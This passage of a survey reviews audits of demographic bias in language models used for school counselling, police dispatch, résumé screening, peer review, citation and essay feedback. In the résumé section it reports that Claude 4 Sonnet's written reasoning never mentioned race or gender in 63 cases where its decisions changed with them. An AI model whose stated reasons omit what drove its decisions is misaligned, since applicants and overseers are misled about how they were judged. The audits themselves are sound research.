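Real plans also draw on a pupil's marks and attendance, and these seem to matter a great deal. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, varied both the pupil's background and the amount of information about them, which none of the studies of reference letters did. Six models used a scale from 1 to 4 to answer 243,000 multiple-choice questions, such as which courses or colleges would suit the pupil.

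When the prompt described a pupil only vaguely, stating the pupil's background moved the models' answers by an average of 0.19 points from those for "a student" of no stated background. Adding concrete facts such as grades cut this difference to 0.07. Social class had the strongest effect. In graduation planning, when the prompt gave no other details, low-income pupils scored 0.59 points below the student of no stated background and affluent pupils scored 0.39 above. Stating a pupil's race often raised the score, and African American girls were rated 0.37 points higher in college counselling.

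The models again differed in bias. GPT-5.2 had the least, while DeepSeek Reasoner still had a bias of 0.29 points even when it was given average grades and attendance figures. These results don't show how the models would write a school record, because the models could answer only with a letter from A to D.

### Policing

Police dispatchers decide how urgently to respond to a call, often from a few sentences. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 15 pairs of simulated emergency calls in English and Mandarin Chinese. The models assigned each call one of five priority levels, ranging from a report by telephone to an immediate specialised response. In five pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, one version described the suspect as a Black man. In the remaining five, the gender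 of someone in the call differed between versions. Each model answered each version 30 times in each language, giving 19,800 answers in total.

The table gives the average size of the shift in priority levels, ignoring its direction.

| Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic dress or Muslim name | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Black suspect | 0.109 | 0.055 |

Almost all the bias came from ambiguous calls. The average shift was 0.015 levels in the six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, and 0.207 levels in the other nine, which included loitering, abandoned bags and past thefts. This fits the evidence from schools that a demographic cue has the most influence when the other facts don't settle the answer.

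The direction of the effect varied with the scenario. A Muslim cue raised the priority of a call about a bag left in a subway station by 0.39 levels in English, but lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.23. A few models produced most of the second effect, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2.00 in Mandarin. When a caller reported that a stranger had followed them home, the models gave the call higher priority if the victim was a woman. They gave a similar call lower priority in English if the stranger was a Black man. Guey and colleagues note that research on human dispatchers has found the opposite. It is unclear whom the lower priority harms, since it means less police attention for the suspect but a slower response for the caller.

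In the comparison for race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no racial description, so the shift could be a response to any description of the suspect. A third version with a white man would settle this. The 30 repetitions also make the results look more certain than they are, because the models ran at temperature zero and the prompts used only ten different opening and closing phrases, three times each. The researchers tested each cue in only five scenarios, so their choice of scenarios may partly explain the larger effect of religion.

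Police forces also use models to draft reports. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Ibrahim, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works from error-prone automatic transcripts of speech. Ibrahim and Fu work for Axon, which sells body cameras and report-writing software to the police. There appears to be no published independent test of whether such reports change with the suspect's race. A researcher could run one by giving the software the same transcript with different descriptions of the suspect, then checking whether each report preserves facts such as whether the suspect complied, whether the officer gave a warning and who used force first.

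Under British police guidance, forces should check AI tools for racial disparities, but they rarely carry out such evaluations or publish them, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to judge the risks of 13 uses of AI. Three groups rated the use of AI to summarise and analyse reports, and one called it low risk and two medium. The groups disagreed more about transcribing and translating calls and interviews, which one group of five considered an unacceptable risk.

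## Whom do models favour when they screen résumés?

Most chat models tested since 2024 slightly favour women when they screen résumés. They show either no clear racial preference or a slight preference for applicants with Black-coded names. Some studies find the opposite, especially those that test other kinds of system or ask about pay. The gaps are usually a few percentage points or less, but they grow when a model has to pick one of two equal applicants or when the prompt describes a real company.

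### Fourteen models and one question

The widest comparison is the June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues, which tested fourteen models from eight developers on entry-level jobs in the United States. Besides the 24,024 pairs that differed in race, every model except Grok 4.1 Fast judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. In the table, positive gaps favour white-coded names or men, and negative gaps favour Black-coded names or women. Asterisks mark gaps that are still significant after correction for multiple tests.

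| Model | Released | Yes answers (race test) | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
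| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | n/a |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

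(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which is probably a slip for 2025.)

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that clearly favoured white-coded names or men. Seven of the thirteen later models favoured Black-coded names, and nine of the twelve with gender results favoured women.

The race and gender gaps in OpenAI's models reversed between 2023 and 2024, then came close to zero by 2026. The race gap went from +2.12 points to −0.61 and then −0.14, and the gender gap from +1.92 to −1.85 and then +0.11. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed the models past neutrality and later brought them back. Other developers' models don't show this return to neutrality. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is the newest model in the audit and has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names. Size may matter as much as date, since Meta's two models came out four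 months apart and the smaller one had a far larger race gap. The initial reversal in OpenAI's models is also uncertain, because it rests on a single model from 2023.

How much a gap matters depends on how many applicants the model accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, rejecting roughly 8% of those with white-coded names and 10% of those with Black-coded names. Applicants with Black-coded names were therefore about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25%. If that figure is the average of the rates for men and women, it accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. None of the race gaps comes close to that threshold.

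A gap near zero means only that neither group gains on average. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of the race pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but those differences favoured each group almost equally often (871 to 904). Some may be random variation, and others may be effects of particular names that cancel out across the group.

The design limits what the audit can show about real screening tools. Gao and colleagues required one-word answers and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4-mini would otherwise do first. Answer format can change decisions considerably. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that asking older models for a reason made them 15% to 26% less likely to hire a candidate. Gao and colleagues also tested the small, cheap versions from several developers, such as Haiku,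 Flash and mini, and used a single prompt with a job title but no job description. GPT-oss-120b answered yes 13% of the time in the race test and 45% of the time in the gender test, although the profiles came from the same procedure. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, so that model's figures deserve less trust than the others.

### Model generation

The largest other study of GPT-3.5 Turbo found that it favours women over men, which suggests that a model's date does not explain the direction of its bias. An, Huang and colleagues created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. They summarise the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 points more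 and Black men 0.30 points less. All five models, which also included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

Such small differences matter only near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would then raise Black women's chances of passing by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4.

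The average difference between Black and white candidates hides nearly all of this, because the women's gains and the men's losses almost cancel. An early version of the study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), puts that average at 0.07 points, which is not significant at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues report race gaps only for men and women together, so a model that favours Black-coded names in their table could still mark down Black men.

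The two studies may have reached opposite findings on gender because they used different cut-offs, or possibly different versions of GPT-3.5. When a model accepts 91% of applicants, the gender gap depends on how it treats the weakest tenth, whereas with a cut-off of 80 the gap depends on how it treats those near the top third. A model could favour men among weak applicants and women among strong ones, though neither study tested this.

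Other studies of older models also found that they favoured women. In the 2024 test by Wang and colleagues, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. Gerszberg and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns, and on average the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and candidates who were not white.

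The evidence that bias reversed between model generations is weak for gender, since models from 2023 and early 2024 already tended to favour women in most tests. It is somewhat stronger for race. An and colleagues found that models from 2023 and 2024 penalised Black men, and none of the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured white-coded names. The five current models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested had no detectable race gap in hiring either.

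### Scores and forced choices

The form of the question greatly affects the size of the gap. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested this with the same 22 models and CVs. In the first experiment, each model read a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and picked the better candidate. It then judged the same pair with the names swapped, so a model that ignored names would choose women half the time. The models chose women 56.9% of the time, and all 22 chose women more often than men.

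When Rozado asked the models to rate each CV by itself from 1 to 10, the women's advantage almost disappeared (0.09 standard deviations overall), and no single model's gap was significant after correction. The names caused the preference in the paired test, because the models chose men and women equally often when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced which label each sex received.

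The most likely explanation is that the two CVs were usually about equally good, as in Chen and Xiao's experiment with ties, so the model had little else to base its choice on. The order of the CVs mattered even more than gender in Rozado's test, where the models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Rozado notes that employers often face such close choices among finalists.

Models forced to choose between a man and a woman do not always favour the woman. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked six small open-weight models which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. They then reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms." to check whether it affected the choice. The table shows how often each model recommended the woman.

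| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

Three of the six models favoured women even with the options in their original order, so the figures don't support the abstract's claim that most of the models tend to favour men. Averaged over both orders, only Qwen and Llama 3.1 favoured men. Ministral had almost no preference between men and women but chose according to the order of the options nearly every time.

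These models also had no résumé to read, so they had to decide from the job advertisement alone whether a man or a woman should get the interview. This measures what they associate with the job more than how they would judge an applicant. That probably explains why the percentages are so extreme, and much of the difference between studies in the size of the bias, but it can't explain why two models lean in opposite directions on the same question.

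### Retrieval systems

The strongest evidence of a preference for white men comes from retrieval models, also known as embedding models, rather than from models that answer questions. Retrieval models convert a job description and each résumé into long lists of numbers that represent the content, then rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job. The name is part of the text, so changing it changes the numbers slightly and can move a résumé up or down the ranking.

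Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models in 2024, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that the models were tested on 550 real résumés and preferred white-sounding names in 85% of cases and women's names in 11%. They never favoured names associated with Black men over names associated with white men. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also describes the discrimination as worst for Black men. These percentages measure how often the models preferred one group, so they can't be compared directly with a callback gap, which measures the size of a group's advantage.

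The type of system may explain the disagreement. Much of a chat model's post-training concerns the answers it gives to people, and a system that only ranks by similarity may benefit little from it. The models Wilson and Caliskan tested are also old. Their result still matters to employers, because a company could use retrieval to cut 2,000 applications to 100 and a chat model to judge those 100. An audit of the chat model alone would miss any bias in the retrieval step.

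### Occupation

Models tend to favour women more in jobs that women usually do. Across the 70 professions in Rozado's study, women's share of the models' picks correlated at 0.48 with their share of the profession's workforce in the United States. The models chose women more often than men in every profession, though the difference was not significant for carpenters. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's study, models recommended men more for construction and women more for personal care.

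*Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) shows the pattern in scores. The researchers generated 2,350 CVs for each of six occupations, using common Mexican names and real Mexican employers, and had GPT-4o score them from 1 to 10 in groups of ten. They then switched each candidate's first name and stated gender, shuffled the groups and had GPT-4o score everyone again. The last column of the table is half the difference between the two changes in score, which removes any general rise or fall between the rounds.

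| Occupation | Change when a woman becomes a man | Change when a man becomes a woman | Advantage for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | −0.30 | +0.25 | 0.27 |
| Nurse | −0.26 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cleaning supervisor | −0.17 | +0.12 | 0.14 |
| Chief financial officer | −0.11 | +0.07 | 0.09 |
| Software developer | −0.06 | +0.09 | 0.08 |
| Truck driver | +0.15 | +0.07 | −0.04 |

Both male and female truck drivers gained from the switch. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o scored truck drivers a little higher in the second round whatever their gender. After allowing for that, men are about 0.04 points ahead, which could easily be due to chance.

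Small average differences can become larger in shortlists. Women made up half of the nursing candidates but 74.5% of the top 2%. However, that top group contains only 47 CVs, and the equivalent figure for chief financial officers, 59.6%, is within the range expected by chance.

Occupation changes the size of the gap considerably and occasionally reverses it. This could explain why a study of nurses disagrees with a study of truck drivers, but not why Gao and colleagues disagree with An and colleagues about GPT-3.5. Both studies covered a broad range of entry-level jobs, and An and colleagues report the same pattern in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

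### The cue, and the question about pay

Most audits change only a name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026) changed several cues that might also differ together in real applications. It used 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title (such as Mr. or Mrs.), pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive words, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Five models then estimated a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert in human resources.

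The man's version got a higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The researchers then took 300 of the résumés and swapped the descriptive words, so that some men were "empathetic" and some women "decisive". The words associated with men raised the estimate in all eight cases tested. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the recruiter role but only one of four in the expert role. A good part of the gap therefore reflects the adjectives, which applicants of either sex could use.

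The race results from the same study varied widely between models. With GPT-3.5 as the recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant, while with Llama none were. The race results are also hard to interpret. When the researchers tested whether four models could tell which group a version belonged to, the models identified only 8% of the white versions as white, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

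These findings concern pay, not selection, so they need not contradict the studies in which women come out ahead. Gerszberg and colleagues tested both, in separate prompts. Their models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but most offered them less money. GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions. Averaged over all industries, the pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar. The lower offers may be due to the many examples of women earning less in the models' training text.

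Less obvious cues can also affect selection. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so this test isolates the effect of race less well than one that varies names.

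Having a name on a résumé can change its score, whichever group the name suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with copies that had no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name. One Claude model gave two stronger candidates higher scores with names from any of the three groups. Comparing only Black names with no name would have made both effects look like racial bias.

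### A real company in the prompt

Models that show almost no demographic gap with a simple prompt can show one when the prompt describes the employer. Karvonen and Marks gave models real IT résumés and asked whether to interview each person. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 points for all four open-weight models they tested. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral's 24B model rose from about 2 points to 11, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points. Every racial gap favoured Black candidates. The gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller.

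Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Meta's careers page includes phrases about welcoming different backgrounds, which might have pushed the models towards minority candidates, but the gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted them. The study did not rule out another possible cause, a warning against discrimination that appeared in every prompt, plain or detailed. Models may respond differently to a description of a large American company when the prompt also warns against bias.

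This is probably the main reason Karvonen and Marks found larger race gaps than Gao and colleagues, whose prompt named the employer but did not describe it or limit how many applicants the model could accept. The role in the prompt can have an even larger effect. Llama 3.1 recommended the woman for 11% of the jobs when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told it to act like a disagreeable person, and for more than 95% when they told it to be very open to new experience.

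### Country

The limited evidence from outside the United States gives little reason to think that the country alone reverses the results. GPT-4o favoured women in Mexico, much as chat models did in most tests with American names. The extreme results from India have more to do with the two-way choice and the missing résumé than with Indian jobs, since one model recommended women 93% of the time and another 18% for the same advertisements.

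Local customs create problems that an American test would miss. About 2% of the Indian advertisements stated a preference for men or for women. Llama 3.1 recommended the man 87% of the time when the advertisement specified a man, and the woman 90% of the time when it specified a woman. Following the employer's stated preference may lead to discrimination more directly than any association with a name.

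Caste is another concern in India. Roy and colleagues gave four open-weight models versions of each résumé with surnames linked to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, or with other surnames. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. Some individual scores did differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened software résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", although it had given the full version 85 under both names. Differences this large also occurred in the other direction, and the researchers picked the examples afterwards from a very large number of scores, so the examples are weak evidence of caste bias. Roy and colleagues also cite a 2025 working paper by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often.

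The same four models also judged résumés with names typical of five US racial and ethnic groups, and the results depended more on the model than on the country the names came from. Three models showed no significant differences, while Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

### New unequal treatment, or an overcorrection?

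One way to read a gap that favours women or minorities is as a new form of unequal treatment. If Claude 3 Haiku rejects a man it would have advanced under a woman's name, he has lost an interview because of his sex, and it makes no difference to him that other employers discriminate against women. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction a failure of equal treatment.

The other reading is that developers tried to remove an old bias and went too far. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training meant to correct bias is responsible, though they say the cause is unclear. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model may overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer. This reading is compatible with the first, which concerns the effect on applicants rather than its cause.

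Human employers still favour white applicants, by 2.1 points in Kline and colleagues' experiment. A model that overcorrects in favour of Black applicants would offset this bias only in the totals, because the Black applicant who gets an extra interview at one company is usually not the person whom another company turned away.

The evidence that overcorrection is the cause is weaker than it first appears. Gao and colleagues argue that a common mechanism in post-training shifted both racial and gender preferences, because models that favour Black-coded names also tend to favour women. But across the thirteen models for which they report both gaps, the correlation between the two is about 0.3, and it is roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, has by far the largest gap in favour of women but no significant race gap, while Llama 3.1 8B has the largest race gap but only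 a modest gender gap.

The pattern across occupations also fits poorly with a correction for past discrimination, which should help women most where they are scarce, such as in finance and software. Cruz and colleagues found the largest advantage for women in teaching and nursing, and Rozado's correlation is consistent with this. This looks like a stereotype about who suits which job, added to a general preference for women. Post-training might explain the general preference but would not explain the stereotype, and none of these audits compared a model's decisions before and after post-training.

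## Do models judge essays and papers by who wrote them?

Language models that review scientific papers often give slightly higher scores when the author appears to work at a famous university. The author's gender has a smaller effect, and some models favor men while others favor women. An editor can prevent both effects by hiding the author's name and university, but the writing may still suggest where the author grew up or which language they learned first. Models respond to those clues too, and they respond more consistently to African American English than to names.

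### University and reputation

In peer review, researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They kept each paper the same and changed only its author, who worked at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. In a separate comparison, they changed the author from a man to a woman. The table shows how often each version of an accepted paper got the higher score out of ten. The remaining comparisons were ties.

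| Model | Stronger university higher | Weaker university higher | Man higher (at MIT) | Woman higher (at MIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% | 9.4% | 10.4% | 8.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.0% |
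| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 10.0% |

All nine models favoured the stronger universities. The margin was less than one percentage point for Meta's two Llama models and 18 points for Gemini. Some of the reviews mentioned affiliation explicitly. One included the comment "the authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", and Gemini listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos among its minor concerns.

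Macharla Vasu and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind each score and found what they call hidden bias. By this measure, Ministral favored the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. But a difference of as little as 0.01 points counts as favoring one university. The percentages measure only the direction of the differences, most of which were too small to change the score the model gave.

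The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prestige, because the researchers matched the authors' names to each university's country and the weaker group included universities in Nigeria and Ethiopia. A model could have been responding to the country or the name.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by pairing Harvard and Stanford with less famous public universities in the same states and assigning names independently of university. GPT-4o-mini judged ten published papers under 40 names, 50 times for each combination. As an editor, it gave papers attributed to the less famous universities quality scores about 1% lower, at most one point on the 100-point scale. As a reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with 6.7% of those attributed to Harvard or Stanford. The effect on rejections would probably be larger for weaker papers,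 since these ten had been published in a leading journal and were rarely close to rejection. Ten papers is also a small sample, and judging the same papers repeatedly doesn't broaden it.

An author's fame can affect ratings more than their university does. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) put different authors' names on 330 economics papers and had four models rate them from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). GPT-4o mini rated a paper 0.39 points higher under the name of a top male economist than with no name. That difference was larger than the one between papers from journals ranked in the top 25 and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Invented names made no detectable difference.

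The wording of the cue also matters. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that adding one sentence attributing a paper to a "world-leading lab" raised scores by 0.25 points on average, while attributing it to a "lesser-known institution" lowered them by 0.72. Such a sentence comes close to stating how good the authors are, whereas a university's name leaves the model to infer it.

Two studies found no significant effect of affiliation, but neither is very reassuring. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two open-weight models 165 ICLR papers with prestigious, obscure or no affiliations, and the average scores differed by no more than 0.06 points. But the models could hardly tell good papers from bad ones, which left little room for favouritism. Human reviewers gave clear rejects an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8, while the models, reading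 the text alone, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. They also missed 88% of the errors Alharbi planted.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 papers came from. The best model was right 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Affiliation had no significant effect, although two models came close (p-values of 0.054 and 0.08). The statistical test treated the three versions of each paper as unrelated papers, which makes small effects harder to detect.

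Reputation seems to influence human reviewers more than it influences models. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment that used a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When reviewers saw only the little-known researcher's name, 65.4% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when they saw no name and 22.6% when they saw the laureate's. Shen and colleagues cite a study of GPT-3.5 in which a better affiliation raised acceptance by 1.7 points, compared with 12.5 points in earlier research on people. These comparisons are rough because the people and the models judged different papers.

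### Gender, race and country

The table in *Justice in Judgment* shows four models favouring men and five favouring women. GPT-4o Mini and Mistral Small favoured women for both accepted and rejected papers, whether the author was at MIT or the University of Gondar in Ethiopia.

Howell and colleagues found that gender and race changed GPT-4o-mini's scores by 0.3% or less. A few of these small penalties, for women and for Black authors, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the clearest pattern that remained involved gender and university together. Women's results relative to men's were worse at the less famous universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in reviewer scores and 1.6 percentage points in rejections. Averaging over all four universities mostly hides this difference.

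Three of the four models in the economics experiment rated papers by top women lower than papers by top men. This may be another effect of fame, since the five highest-ranked men in economics are probably better known than the five highest-ranked women. The models did not rate papers lower when they carried invented women's names.

The evidence that models judge papers by country is weaker. In the same economics experiment, Gemma rated papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa lower than anonymous ones, and Claude heavily penalised papers from the Thai university. But the comparison universities (MIT, Harvard and the London School of Economics) were both in the United States or Britain and more famous for economics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of country from that of prestige. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites an analysis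 in which a model tended to give higher scores to papers from large Western countries, but it compared different papers, which may have differed in quality.

A related task does separate countries from universities. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people from different countries. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, mainly those from poor countries. Two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the Global North. When only one person asked, every model agreed to share, so the preference appeared only when the model had to turn someone down. A preference for sharing an article with a colleague who can't afford it needn't carry over to judging that colleague's paper.

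### Choosing which papers to cite

Researchers also use models to decide which papers to cite, and citations affect careers. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) gave four models the title and abstract of an article and a list of 20 to 48 papers it had cited, and asked for the ten most relevant. The study replaced all the authors' names with invented male or female names, and rotated them so that every paper appeared with both. The test covered 660 articles from 22 fields.

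GPT-4o favoured papers with male authors. When men had written most of the papers on the list, it chose a paper about 6% more often under men's names than under women's, so a paper it picked 30% of the time under women's names would be picked about 32% of the time under men's. When women had written most of the papers, it still favoured men's names by about 4%. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku instead favoured whichever gender had written most of the papers, Sonnet by about 4% in both cases.

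None of the models showed a significant gap when the list was evenly split. That makes sense for the Claude models, but GPT-4o's steady preference for men should have produced a gap there too, and He doesn't explain why it didn't. A preference for the majority would hurt women in engineering and men in nursing, and would slightly worsen an existing imbalance in citations.

### Feedback on pupils' essays

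Language models can give different feedback on the same essay depending on what they are told about the pupil who wrote it. *Marked Pedagogies* tested this by asking four models, the newest of them Llama 3.3, to comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. The prompt added one fact about the pupil, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White".

Pupils described as Black got more praise and more encouragement to draw on personal experience, but less advice about evidence, spelling and grammar. Those described as Hispanic got more corrections of their English, as did pupils described as English language learners. Comments for girls more often included words such as "love" and "empathy", while White pupils and boys got more criticism of their arguments. Praise gives a pupil less help with revising, though it may sound kinder. According to research that the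 study cites, teachers also sometimes withhold criticism from minority pupils for fear of appearing racist.

The reported size of the effect is less reliable than the pattern. Stating that a pupil was Black raised the share of words typical of feedback for Black pupils from 1.0% to 2.9%. But the researchers had picked those words because they were more common in that same feedback, so an increase was almost guaranteed. The effects were smaller and less consistent when they used names such as Lakisha and Juan instead. A teacher who pastes in an essay with a name on it would probably see a much smaller effect than one who states the pupil's race.

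It is still unclear whether models give girls softer or more directive feedback. *Marked Pedagogies* found softer wording for them, such as "consider" and "may". *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) changed gendered words in the essays, such as "he" to "she", and found that feedback on the female versions was often more directive. Stating a pupil's gender in the prompt may have a different effect from implying it in the essay, and the models also differed.

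### When the writing gives the author away

A name-swap test can't detect a penalty for the way someone writes. Suppose a model takes half a point off any essay in African American English. If a researcher submits one such essay under the name Emily and again under the name Lakisha, it loses half a point both times, and the test shows no bias. To find the penalty, the researcher has to change only the dialect and keep the name and content the same.

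African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. "He be working", for example, means that he usually works, not that he is working now. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in this dialect and one in standard English, and asked what the writer was like. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the results: the models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt mentioned race but judged the writer negatively when only the dialect suggested the writer's race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had more post-training with human feedback. Post-training may have taught the models to be careful when race comes up without changing how they react to the dialect.

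Newer models still do this. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English lower for professional tone, by 0.77 points on average, and rated their writers as less educated, by 0.69. The lower ratings for professional tone are not very surprising, because many people use "professional" to mean standard English. The lower ratings for hireability and intelligence are harder to defend. Hireability ratings were lower in all 19 models, significantly so in 14, and intelligence ratings were significantly lower in 11. The pattern was much less uniform when names, rather than dialect, signalled race.

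*Rejected Dialects* (2025) found the same preference in reward models, which score possible answers during a language model's post-training. They preferred answers in standard English even when the user had written in African American English.

The penalty may be larger when a model compares texts than when it rates them one at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested both formats on pairs of tweets and reported more bias when the model saw the two together.

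### Rewriting the same paper

The same kind of test works on longer documents. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, each in four styles: typical of native speakers, typical of non-native speakers, confident and hesitant. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the versions separately.

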